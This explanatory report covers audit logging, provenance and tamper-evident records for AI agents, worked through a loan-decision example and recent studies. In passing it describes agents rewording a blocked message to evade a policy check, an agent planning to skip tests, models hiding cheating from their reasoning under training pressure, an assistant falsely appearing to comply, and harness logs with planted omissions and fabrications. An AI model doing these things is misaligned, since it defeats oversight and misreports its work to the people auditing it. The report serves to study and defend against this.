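Suppose the lender adds an agent that gathers information before the model scores an application. It can query a credit bureau, read payslips, and email an applicant's employer to confirm an income. Each of these is a tool call, a request from the agent to other software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a call by seven elements: the chain of people and agents whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments (the details passed to the tool), the scope of the permission, the time and session, and evidence of where the underlying content came from. The last element matters because an employer's reply could contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

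These elements describe a request, but an investigator also needs the data it returned. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer support agent that looks up a user's order history before offering advice. When a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. A log without the returned data would show a lookup followed by advice, as it would if the lookup had succeeded.

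Failed and repeated calls need entries too. If the bureau does not respond and the agent tries again, an auditor could mistake one query for two. *Mnemosyne*'s sample record includes an idempotency key, a label shared by all attempts at the same action. The receiving software uses the key to carry out the action only once, and an auditor can use it to group the attempts.

Nian and colleagues show why logs should record blocked attempts. In one of their scenarios, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or reworded its message to get around them.

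An approval is useful as evidence only if the auditor knows what the person approved. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, an open community for software security, that audit logs of security-critical actions record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. Conversations are harder to interpret. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which presents a method for labelling the steps in agent logs, notes that a customer's reply may supply a value, make a choice or authorise a pending change, and the log often doesn't show which. So the lender should store the officer's answer with the exact question it answered.

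*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log captures the complete decision when agents hand work to each other. The usual remedy is a correlation identifier, a number that every system includes in its log entries about the same task. Each entry can also name the entry that caused it, so that an auditor can trace an email back through two agents to the officer who started the task. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes that audits link users' prompts and approvals to the resulting tool calls, even across organisations. The lender can use its application number as the correlation identifier internally, but the credit bureau would have to agree to store it.

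### Measuring what a log captures

Nian and colleagues define several measures of how much a log contains. The *action coverage rate* is the share of policy-relevant actions for which the log holds at least one field. *Record fidelity* is the share of necessary fields that the log holds for each covered action, averaged across those actions. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of a run's phases, such as a retry or an approval, that an auditor can identify from the log. *Gap burden* is the total length of the missing phases, in time or in steps.

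Suppose the auditors stage a test run in which the lender's agent takes ten steps on one application, so they know every step. The record of each step needs four fields: the action, its arguments, the result and the time.

| Steps | What happened | Phase | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reads the application; queries the bureau, which does not respond | Collection | Step 1 in full; step 2 has only action and time |
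| 3 | Repeats the query | Retry | Only action and time |
| 4 | Tries to email the employer; a policy check stops it | Blocked attempt | Nothing |
| 5–6 | Asks an officer for permission; the officer approves | Approval | Nothing |
| 7–8 | Sends the email; reads the reply | Confirmation | Both in full |
| 9–10 | Sends the file for scoring; receives the recommendation | Handoff | Both in full |

The log covers seven of the ten actions, so the action coverage rate is 0.7. Five of the seven have all four fields and two have half of them, so record fidelity is (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 7, or about 0.86. Without arguments or results, the retry looks like a second, unrelated query, so an auditor can identify only three of the six phases, and phase coverage is 0.5. The gap burden is four steps. The log does not record whether anyone approved the email, though a fidelity of 0.86 might look respectable in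 a report to management.

To calculate these figures, an auditor has to know what really happened. That is easy in a staged run, but in normal operation an auditor can't tell from the log how many actions it left out, and so needs another source for the total. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phase coverage, since a log with no retry phase may mean that no retry occurred or that nobody recorded it. They suggest start and end markers for each phase as a possible solution. They give no empirical guidance on how high any of the figures should be.

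High coverage also does not guarantee that an auditor can check a given policy. Suppose the lender repairs its log to include all ten steps, with full details of the bureau queries, but the approval entry omits the officer's identity. The action coverage rate is now 1.0. Three of the lender's five policies for this agent depend on the missing field: the approver must have completed privacy training, must not be the officer who later decides the application, and must not approve more than 50 emails a day. These three are undecidable in every run with this log design. An auditor can still check the other two, which require approval to come before the email and allow the agent to query the bureau only about the applicant. The share of decidable policies is therefore 0.4.

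Leaving a field out of the log affects every policy that depends on it, so the lender should write the policies first and use them to decide which fields to log. A linked record, such as the loan software's login history, can sometimes supply the missing information, but only if the lender designed the link in advance.

Agent Audit, a tool that scans code without running it, produced 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the language model. The count of 617 is poor evidence about how many projects keep inadequate logs, because nobody measured the projects' logs. Nian and colleagues reason that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. Some of the findings may also be false positives. Only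 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned a different platform, automated triage set aside 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because the platform deliberately trusts its extensions.

The second measurement is of the delay added by Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. This is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The measured delay covers only the software's own checks, not the minutes a call may wait for an officer, and the lender's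 cost of storing the records was not measured. Aegis records the immediate caller more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. The research group built both tools itself and has not yet carried out a complete audit with them, so independent replication would help.

### How people and the AI divided the work

Even a log with high coverage may describe only what the software did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that this is inadequate where people and a high-risk AI system work together. Typical logs hold inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. Many serious failures, the paper argues, come instead from confusion over who was supposed to do what, from checks that nobody carried out, and from mistakes that nobody repaired. It proposes a minimum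 record with six items, which might look like this at the lender:

- *Authority transitions:* the moment when an application passes from the agent to an officer, or from the officer to a manager.
- *Declared and observed role:* the lender calls the system an adviser, but officers may accept nearly all its recommendations within seconds.
- *Oversight checkpoints:* each point at which an officer was due to check something, and whether the officer did so.
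- *Repair episodes:* an officer corrects the income figure and asks for a new recommendation.
- *Grounding signals:* signs that the officer and the system worked from the same facts, such as the officer opening the payslip.
- *Final decision ownership:* the person who answers for the refusal.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) compared agents that edit code, agents that work through a company's browser, and agents that handle services such as travel bookings. In all three settings, the traces suited developers and evaluators, checkpoints appeared without times, and the record included no way to contest an action. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026), on software that helps teachers build applications, proposes an untested design that would record at each handoff what changed, who or what changed it, the evidence for the result and how someone could dispute it.

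The workshop paper illustrates its record with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. These examples can show what the record would contain, but not whether it helps auditors reach better verdicts. Some items in the record would be hard to collect automatically. Software can log when an officer opened a file, but someone has to infer the system's "observed role" from thousands of decisions.

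The legal argument is also open to doubt. The paper presents its record as a technical interpretation of Article 12 and considers ordinary logs insufficient to conform. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and relies instead on the human oversight duty in Article 14. If the lender's records do not show whether an officer could have intervened in a particular case, they cannot serve as evidence that effective oversight was possible in that case. This reading is easier to defend because it does not depend on reading six unmentioned items into Article 12. It also claims only that a better record helps show that the oversight duty was met, not that keeping the record fulfils that duty.

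### A model's own account of its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, in text known as a chain of thought. This text can help supply the explanation missing from the rest of the log, and an incriminating passage is a valuable lead. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But they also cite a 2025 finding that strong training pressure on this text, such as penalising a model for reasoning about cheating, can lead models to hide the behaviour, so a chain of thought that looks innocent proves little.

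A model's statements about what it will do are no more reliable. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a podcast about a paper of that name, opens with an illustrative scenario in which an auditor asks an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty through a single batched call. A separate record of actions is useful here because someone who read only the conversation would think the assistant had complied, whereas the tool log contains one call instead of fifty.

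Explanations given later are weaker still. If an investigator asks a language model in June why it recommended a refusal in March, the model generates new text from whatever the investigator supplies, and it may have been updated since March. The answer may be plausible, but it is not a record of what happened in March. With a conventional scoring model, by contrast, another analyst can recalculate how much each input contributed to the score and check the result, provided the lender kept the model version and the inputs.

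Reasoning text is still worth keeping because an action log does not show why an agent acted. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an Internet-Draft on preserving agents' conversations, aims to let operators compare what an agent was meant to do with what it did. An auditor needs both kinds of record to make that comparison. The lender should label reasoning text as written by the model and should never let the software copy it into the field for the officer's reason.

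### Privacy, retention and access

The sample loan record contains an applicant's income and debts, and it follows an officer's work almost minute by minute. This level of detail can conflict with EU data protection law, which requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs (data minimisation). Software makers sometimes resolve the conflict with a default setting. According to NVIDIA's *interaction types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails software, the function that extracts interaction logs leaves content out of trace events unless someone enables content logging. The default is sensible for privacy, but an auditor should check the setting before assuming that the log contains what a user or a model wrote.

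One answer is to keep only the fields that a policy, a likely complaint or a law requires. For instance, R-2 needs the officer's estimate and the time of the decision, but not a recording of the officer's screen. The lender can also split the record, keeping application numbers, times, versions and decisions in the main log, and incomes and payslips in a separate encrypted store with tighter access. The log can identify officers by staff number, while the personnel department keeps the list of names. An auditor can then see that one officer made 400 decisions in a day, and learn the officer's name only if there is a reason to ask.

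Sharif's draft replaces inputs and outputs with hashes, the digital fingerprints that the mail gateway used for attachments. If the lender later produces a payslip, the auditor can confirm that it is the file the system received. But nobody can rebuild a lost payslip from its hash, so hashing helps only while someone keeps the original. Hashing also protects short values poorly unless the calculation includes a secret key, because anyone who knows the method can hash every plausible monthly income and see which one matches.

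When content is deleted, the draft keeps a tombstone in the log, an entry marking where the content was. The lender could then still show that officer 417 refused an application on 14 March, but nobody could reassess the refusal. Nian and colleagues list redaction, controlled access and cryptographic methods as promising, but say they have not established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

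Retention raises the same conflict, because data protection law can displace the AI Act's six-month minimum. AESIA advises setting the period by the purpose of the record and the applicable rules, which suggests more than one period for the lender. It might keep the inputs for an approved loan until the borrower has repaid it, since a default would call the approval into question. It might delete the inputs for a refused loan once the time for complaints and legal claims has passed.

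AESIA also recommends logging each access to the records, including the user, their permission level, their location and the time, and suggests letting people work from a copy to protect the original. The lender's developers could then see technical fields without applicants' details, while auditors could open full cases, with each access logged. Under the guide, someone must authorise and document every deletion, and records involved in a legal process must be kept until their deletion is authorised. At the lender, this hold must apply to all four writers. Otherwise, the mailing firm's scheduled deletion might remove the only entry that comes from outside the lender.

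## Tracing an output back to data, model version and approvals

If the record of a loan refusal labels the model "version 4.2", an investigator has to trace that label to other records to find out which past loans the model was trained on or who approved it for use. Data lineage is the record of where a dataset came from, how it changed, and which models and outputs used it. If an organisation records the same history for its models and decisions, the records form a graph. Its points are datasets, processing steps, training runs, model versions, deployments and outputs, and its lines show which step used or produced which item.

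In the lender's graph, one path starts at an extract of past loans and runs through a cleaning step to a training dataset, a training run, model version 4.2, its deployment and a recommendation. A second path runs from the applicant's income and debts to the same recommendation. A fault on either path could have caused a wrongful refusal, so an investigator needs both.

### Entities, activities and agents

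The web standards body W3C publishes a general vocabulary for such graphs, called PROV. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define the formal model, and Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain it through examples. It has three basic notions:

- An *entity* is a thing whose history matters, such as a delivery of income data, a training dataset, version 4.2 or a single recommendation.
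- An *activity* uses entities and generates new ones. Cleaning the data, training the model and scoring an application are all activities.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity. Agents can be people, organisations or software, and one can act on behalf of another, as a data scientist does for the lender.

PROV can also record the role an entity played in an activity and the plan, or instructions, that an agent followed. Roles matter because the same dataset can be used to train a model or to test it. If the lender used one dataset for both, version 4.2's measured accuracy would be too high, and an auditor could discover this only if the graph recorded the roles.

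Gil and Miles describe an invented blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She traces the chart back to the step that grouped the figures by region, finds nothing wrong there, and then checks the government dataset behind the chart, which lacks the figures for one postal area. The agency issues a revised dataset and the chart company draws a new chart. Betty can then trace forwards to confirm that the new chart derives from the revised data. The recorded times show that the corrected chart appeared about a month after the faulty one.

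In PROV, each revision creates a new entity, linked to the one it replaces, so the lender should never overwrite a dataset or a model. If the lender trains version 4.3 partly on the outcomes of loans that version 4.2 recommended, the graph must record the two versions as separate entities. Otherwise, version 4.2 will appear to have been trained on the outcomes of its own recommendations.

### How version identifiers and hashes join the parts

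The lender's data team, model developers and loan software all keep their own records, and an auditor can connect these only if they use the same name for the same thing. Names like "loans_final" are unreliable because someone can replace the file and keep the name. A hash of the file's contents solves this problem. The data team computes a hash when it releases the training dataset, and the training software computes another when it reads the file. If the two match, the model was trained on the dataset the team released.

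A version identifier such as "4.2" is easier to read than a hash and shows the order of releases, but people assign it and can make mistakes, so the lender should record both. Even reordering a file's rows usually changes its hash, and a different hash shows only that the contents differ, so the lender also needs a note of what changed and why.

The model file is only part of what determines an output. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read applications, and someone changes the prompt from "count regular overtime as income" to "ignore overtime". Recommendations may change the same day, although the model stays the same. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, recommend treating four parts of the configuration as versioned assets, with a record of who changed each and when. Besides prompts, these are:

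- *retrieval indexes*, the searchable stores from which a system fetches documents, such as the lender's credit policy;
- *tool schemas*, which define the tools a model can call and the details it must supply;
- *safety policies*, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or answers.

The lender can list the versions of these parts, the model version and settings like the refusal threshold in one file, and store that file's hash with every decision. Changing any of them then produces a new hash. An auditor who finds two hashes among the March decisions can compare the two files and see, for example, that only the retrieval index changed. Ojewale and colleagues ask organisations to preserve enough detail to tell when a configuration change could plausibly explain a change in results, but not every minor setting.

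### An audit trail that includes approvals

Developers' tools already record much of this technical history. They usually leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and for what reason. Model cards and similar documents contain more of that context, but they describe a model at one moment. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single time-ordered trail for both kinds of information, covering a language model's whole life:

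| Stage | What the trail records |
|---|---|
| Building the base model | Sources and licences of the training data, filtering, training configuration, test results, decision to release |
| Choosing a base model | Exact version, how the organisation obtained it, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, who owns the project |
| Adapting and evaluating it | Versions of the data or configuration, human feedback used in training, test results and their scope, decision that the model is ready |
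| Deploying it | What went live, where and when, settings in use, who may change it or roll it back, limits such as a pilot |
| Operating it | Extent of use, regular checks, signs of drift, incidents, who handled them and what they changed |

The paper treats three kinds of human decision as separate events. An *approval* authorises something, such as using a dataset or releasing a model. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or within a limited scope. An *attestation* states that something is true, for instance that the lender holds a licence for its training data. The record of each event includes the person responsible, the reason, the versions it applies to, any conditions, and supporting documents such as a test report.

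An approval in an email thread may contain the same facts as one in the audit trail, but software cannot easily compare it with what happened next. Suppose a lender's rules require a separate accuracy test for applicants under 25, but the available data include too few of them. The head of risk signs a waiver that lets version 4.2 handle up to a third of applications until 31 March. With the waiver in the trail, an auditor can check what share of decisions used version 4.2 and whether it was still running after 31 March. Without it, the auditor would see that the test was missing but would not know whether someone had accepted the risk or forgotten the test. The auditor can also compare file hashes to check that the approved test report covers the model file the lender deployed.

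Statement 4 of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to provide end-to-end auditability. The suggested measures include recording the system's version and who modified it, under what authority and why.

Ojewale and colleagues divide the software for their audit trail into three layers. In the *capture* layer, small programs called emitters send an event when, for example, a training run ends or someone changes a live setting, and people enter their approvals and waivers through a form. The *store* layer adds these events to a log that links each entry to the previous one by hash, so that later changes to an entry can be detected. In the *use* layer, auditors verify those links, select the events for one model or deployment, compare versions, and export evidence. The log can also record these exports.

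All events share a few fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own rules in a profile. A profile for high-risk systems might require each deployment to be approved beforehand, and software could check this automatically.

An accompanying open-source Python library implements part of the design. A developer can attach it to a common training tool with a few lines of code. Other components register datasets, record hashes of a web service's requests and responses, and let managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations from a command line. Technical events and human decisions can therefore share one log without a major rebuild of existing software.

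The paper reports no field test, so it does not show that such a log would work well in a company. It leaves to future research how developers, auditors and regulators would use a trail and whether having one changes behaviour. The library does not handle confidentiality. It also takes the model identifier from the developer and makes dataset hashes optional, so a careless team could give two models the same name and still produce a log that passes its integrity check.

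The paper's two cases are also hypothetical. In one, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. The trail would give investigators the model version, prompt template, rollout and approvals in force at the time. They would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to understand why the customer received that advice.

### Recalling the decisions that a faulty income feed affected

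Suppose the lender tries out version 4.2 on about a third of its applications throughout March 2028, while version 4.1 handles the rest. Some applicants let the lender get their income figures from a payroll data company. One of them is refused, and in April she complains that the lender used the wrong income. She earns €2,600 a month, but her record shows €2,400.

The auditors first trace the recommendation back to version 4.2, which received the figure of €2,400 from a preparation step. That step took it from a new field labelled "monthly income" in the payroll company's feed. The company confirms that for people paid every four weeks, the field contains four weeks' pay. A year has 13 such periods, so the applicant's monthly income is €2,400 × 13 / 12, or €2,600.

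The auditors then trace forwards from the faulty field to everything that used it. Version 4.1 read an older field, which was correct. Of the 10,000 decisions in March, 3,100 used version 4.2, and the 420 of those that took the income from the feed need review.

If the decision records identified neither the model version nor the income data version, the lender could not use them to tell these cases from the others and would have to review all 10,000. Dates would not help, because both model versions ran all month. Recording the model version alone would reduce the number of cases to review to 3,100. At 20 minutes a case, reviewing all 10,000 would take over 3,300 hours, compared with 140 hours for the 420.

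The auditors must also check whether the faulty field was in version 4.2's training data. If it was, the model may have learned a distorted relationship between income and default, and all 3,100 decisions would need review, including those with correct incomes. Here, the training dataset predates the new field, so the fault reached the model only through the live feed.

Once the lender knows which decisions and versions the fault reached, it can take several steps:

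- **Rollback.** The lender can send all applications to version 4.1, because the graph shows that this version never read the faulty field. This requires the lender to have kept version 4.1 and its settings. The trail should record who authorised the switch.
- **Re-decision.** The lender can correct the incomes and run version 4.2 again on the affected applications. An officer should also reconsider every refusal based on a wrong income, even if the new recommendation is still to refuse, because the officer's own estimate may have relied on the same figure.
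- **Notice.** By matching application numbers with the mailing firm's log, the lender can find which of these applicants received a refusal letter, and tell them what went wrong.
- **Retraining.** Version 4.2 does not need retraining. But if the developers have started to collect March applications as training data for version 4.3, they must correct or remove the faulty records first.

### Where the lineage stops at a supplier

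The lender could trace the fault because the payroll company explained its field, but other suppliers may reveal less. If the lender buys a language model, it usually cannot see the training data, and if the vendor hosts the model, the lender cannot compute a hash of the model file either. PROV allows for such gaps. In Betty's case, the newspaper omitted its editorial process and the chart company did not name its software. She could still trace the chart to its data, but only because the company disclosed the link to the government dataset.

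A hosted model can also change without the lender's knowledge. Suppose the lender requests a model called "assistant-latest", and the vendor replaces the model behind that name on 12 March. The lender's log shows the same name before and after the change, so an auditor would treat two different models as one. If the vendor later announced a fault in the new model, the lender could identify the affected decisions only if the vendor also gave the exact time of the change.

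PROV distinguishes a general entity from its particular versions. In Gil and Miles's example, a newspaper has one identifier for an article in general and another for each version of it. The lender likewise needs its vendor to supply an exact version identifier with every response, backed by a contract that requires notice of changes. If the vendor refuses, the lender can run a fixed set of test applications every morning and look for differences in the answers. This may reveal that something changed, but not what, and a model whose answers vary between runs would produce some false alarms.

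Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for information that a supplier wants to keep secret. The supplier publishes a signed reference to an entry in its log, along with a few harmless details such as the model version, a hash and a general attestation. The lender's auditors can then check that their records refer to the right entry and that nobody has altered it, without seeing the contents. The researchers' library, which keeps its events in a single file, does not demonstrate such an exchange. If the supplier attests that its training data contained no stolen customer records, a valid signature proves only that the supplier made the statement, not that it is true.

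### Evidence from the largest banks

Banks' experience offers some evidence of how hard it is to trace data to its source in practice. In January 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published principles, known as BCBS 239, for how banks collect, combine and report risk data. The financial crisis had shown that banks' systems could not give a broad view of their risks. Banks had about three years to comply.

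The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) has the latest figures, drawn from supervisors' assessments of 31 of the world's most important banks as of June 2022. Only two banks complied fully with all the principles, and no principle was fully met by all 31. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage, which made it harder for them to harmonise their systems and detect defects in their data.

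These ratings cover more than lineage. A bank can miss full compliance because its reports are late or its board pays too little attention. Most banks complied at least largely with most principles, and some of the lower scores may reflect stricter inspections. Still, these are large, closely supervised banks that had more than nine years to prepare.

The Basel Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) calls data lineage a "challenging component" of the principles, though it gives no new figures. The reasons include old systems, scattered data, lineage that changes with the systems, difficulty finding suitable software, and the work needed to trace and maintain lineage. Kutler's *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (2026) reports that, as calculated by the consultancy PwC,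 the banks' average compliance score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, on a scale from 1 to 4.

A lender with one credit model has much less to trace than a global bank. It could probably build a good lineage graph of the model fairly quickly, since its developers control the training and deployment software. The customer data is likely to be harder to trace, because it may pass through old systems and hand-edited spreadsheets before reaching the model. An auditor should therefore ask where the lender's lineage begins, since a graph that starts at "income table, version 12" would not have led anyone to the payroll company's mislabelled field.

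### Use, soundness and cause

Even a complete graph would not have revealed the error in that field to the lender. The payroll company sent the file, the lender received it unaltered, and version 4.2 used it as planned, so every identifier and hash could match while the incomes were wrong. According to the documentation for prov, a software library for PROV records, such records contain someone's account of what happened, which may conflict with another person's. The label "monthly income" was the payroll company's mistaken account of what the field contained.

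Someone has to test data to find out whether they are sound, for example by comparing a sample of the feed with payslips. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) separates controls, which establish accountability and traceability, from tests, which provide empirical evidence about a system, and it classes audit trails as controls. A lender that wants to prove data quality to its regulator therefore needs test results rather than a lineage graph.

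Lineage does not establish causes either. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail can show the order of events without showing that one caused another. Suppose only 160 of the 420 applicants are paid every four weeks, so the other 260 incomes were correct even though they came through the same field. When the lender reruns the 160 applications with corrected incomes and everything else unchanged, the recommendation switches from refusal to approval in 22 cases. In those 22, the wrong income caused the model to recommend refusal. The lender needed the rerun to establish this, and could do it because it had kept version 4.2, its settings and the original inputs.

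## Protecting the record and testing whether it is complete

When the lender reran its March applications, it assumed that nobody had changed the stored inputs since March (integrity) and that no applications were missing (completeness). As Zhao notes, firms often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, but tamper evidence concerns only integrity. Records must be both unaltered and complete to support the claim that an officer reviews every refusal.

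Nian and colleagues grade integrity protection on four levels. At level 0, someone can change entries without detection. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 links the entries by hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed for recording agents offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### How hashes, signatures and checkpoints expose a change

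Here are three entries from the loan software's log for the refusal of 14 March, with hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer 417 opens the application, 10:52:30 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Officer 417 estimates that the applicant can afford €190 a month | 7c1e | 52b0 |
| 3 | Officer 417 refuses, 10:58:12 | 52b0 | e94d |

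The software calculates each hash from the entry's content and the previous hash: *hᵢ* = H(*entryᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*). Suppose that in June, after the applicant complains, someone changes €190 to €90 to make the refusal look better justified. Entry 2 now has a different hash, say 08fa, but entry 3 still contains the old one, 52b0. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find this mismatch between entries 2 and 3.

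A hash chain has two weaknesses. It cannot expose a change to the last entry, because no later hash depends on that entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) altered a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, and a hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the final entry. The second weakness is that anyone who can write to the whole log can change an earlier entry and hide the change by recalculating every hash after it.

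A signature makes this harder. The software signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key cannot sign the rewritten chain, but a lender's administrator with access to the key can.

An externally held checkpoint lets an auditor detect whether an administrator has rewritten the chain. If the lender sends the hash e94d to an outside timestamp service on the evening of 14 March, a chain rewritten in June will end in a different hash, and the auditor will see the mismatch. The lender does not have to share the loan file with the service.

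A Merkle tree lets a single checkpoint cover a batch of entries. The software combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. With three entries, it combines 7c1e with 52b0, pairs e94d with itself because it has no partner, and combines the two results into the root. To prove that entry 2 was in the batch, the lender gives the auditor that entry, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash from the other branch. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the checkpoint. For a batch of 1,024 entries, the lender can prove that one applicant's entry was included by supplying it with ten hashes, without revealing the other 1,023 entries.

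In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each published root includes the one before it, so deleting a whole batch leaves a gap. Their Merkle batches exposed every edit, deletion and reordering, including changes to the last entry, but not forks, in which an operator keeps two valid versions of a log and shows each to different people. The outside checkpoint exposed the fork at all ten positions.

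That design puts its checkpoints on a public blockchain, but its designers say this is justified only when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. A lender and its regulator could agree on a timestamp service instead. They would also need to agree on how often the lender uses it, because the lender can still rewrite anything recorded since the last checkpoint.

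### What this protection misses

An auditor can verify a perfect chain and still have a misleading log, for three reasons:

- **The event was never written.** If a refusal bypasses the loan software, there is no entry to protect.
- **The entry was false when written.** If a fault makes the software enter €190 when the officer typed nothing, the chain preserves the false figure.
- **Someone rewrote the chain before an outsider held a checkpoint.** If the lender sends its first checkpoint on 1 April, it could have rewritten all of March the night before.

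Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. They warn that once an attacker controls the computer that writes the log, nobody can trust new entries.

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing events. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, places recorders on model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 4,417 is missing, the record jumps from 4,416 to 4,418. This works only on channels that have a recorder, and only if the audited system cannot assign the numbers itself.

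### Same records, different worlds

Zhao compares possible histories to argue that a log cannot prove its own completeness. Suppose the lender sent 3,000 refusal letters in March and an officer reviewed every one of those applications. In a second possible history, the lender sent 3,001, and the extra refusal skipped the officer and left no entry in the log. An auditor who has only the log sees the same 3,000 entries in both cases. If the claim is that an officer reviewed every refusal, "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable".

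The argument depends on a simple model with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge these records.
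- If an independent writer records an approval under a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

No sound rule can return "supported" if the independent records' coverage is so limited that, whatever happened, one more violation could have occurred without changing them. For every history in which the claim is true, there would be another with the same records in which it is false. Integrity protections such as signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints of the audited party's own entries do not help. The omitted refusal was never among those entries, so the signatures verify and the checkpoint matches in both histories.

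The proofs take only a few lines, and an experienced auditor would probably find the conclusion obvious. They are still useful because a lender may be tempted to buy better cryptography when a regulator doubts that its log is complete, and the proofs show that applying it to the same log would not resolve that doubt.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous. Dropping it would only add possible histories, so both results would still hold, but an auditor could no longer treat an action in the lender's own log as proof that it happened. The results also give only necessary conditions. An independent mailing log would not be sufficient if an officer could print a refusal letter at a branch and hand it to the applicant.

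*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) goes further and calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". This seems too strong. If the lender's own log shows a refusal that no officer reviewed, that is good evidence against the lender, which had little reason to invent it.

### Testing whether readers notice a false record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HEARSAY*, used coding agents to study two questions that Zhao's model does not address: how often real logs are wrong, and whether a careful reader would notice. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

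The researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents in small new programs, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. They did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they ran on three of the harnesses. They kept their own record of each run, which they call the ledger, outside the harness.

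They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor also found no independently checkable record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. People checked the models' judgements only on other properties, so this finding rests on the two models' reading of the code. It also excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

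To test whether a hash chain would expose false records, the researchers added one to aider, a harness for editing code, and made aider write false records. Fourteen runs contained an omission and another fourteen a fabrication. The hash chain verified on all 28 because it protected whatever aider wrote, true or false. Comparing the records with the ledger exposed all 28.

The researchers then gave records from the Claude runs to three language models and a human panel. Each reader also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code, both from outside the harness. With all of this material, the models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. With only the final code, none named it in more than 17%.

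Readers were much worse at noticing that a record was false. The researchers copied 115 records and made one omission, rewrite or fabrication in each copy. Readers did not know whether they had the original or the altered copy.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
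| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive because the model also rejected two in five clean records. The researchers altered the records with some care, so cruder alterations might be easier to notice. The human participants were volunteers at the researchers' university rather than professional auditors.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records with a fabrication but only 7 of the 14 with an omission. That was too close to its rejection rate for honest records (5 of 13) to be useful. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected honest records more often than those with an omission.

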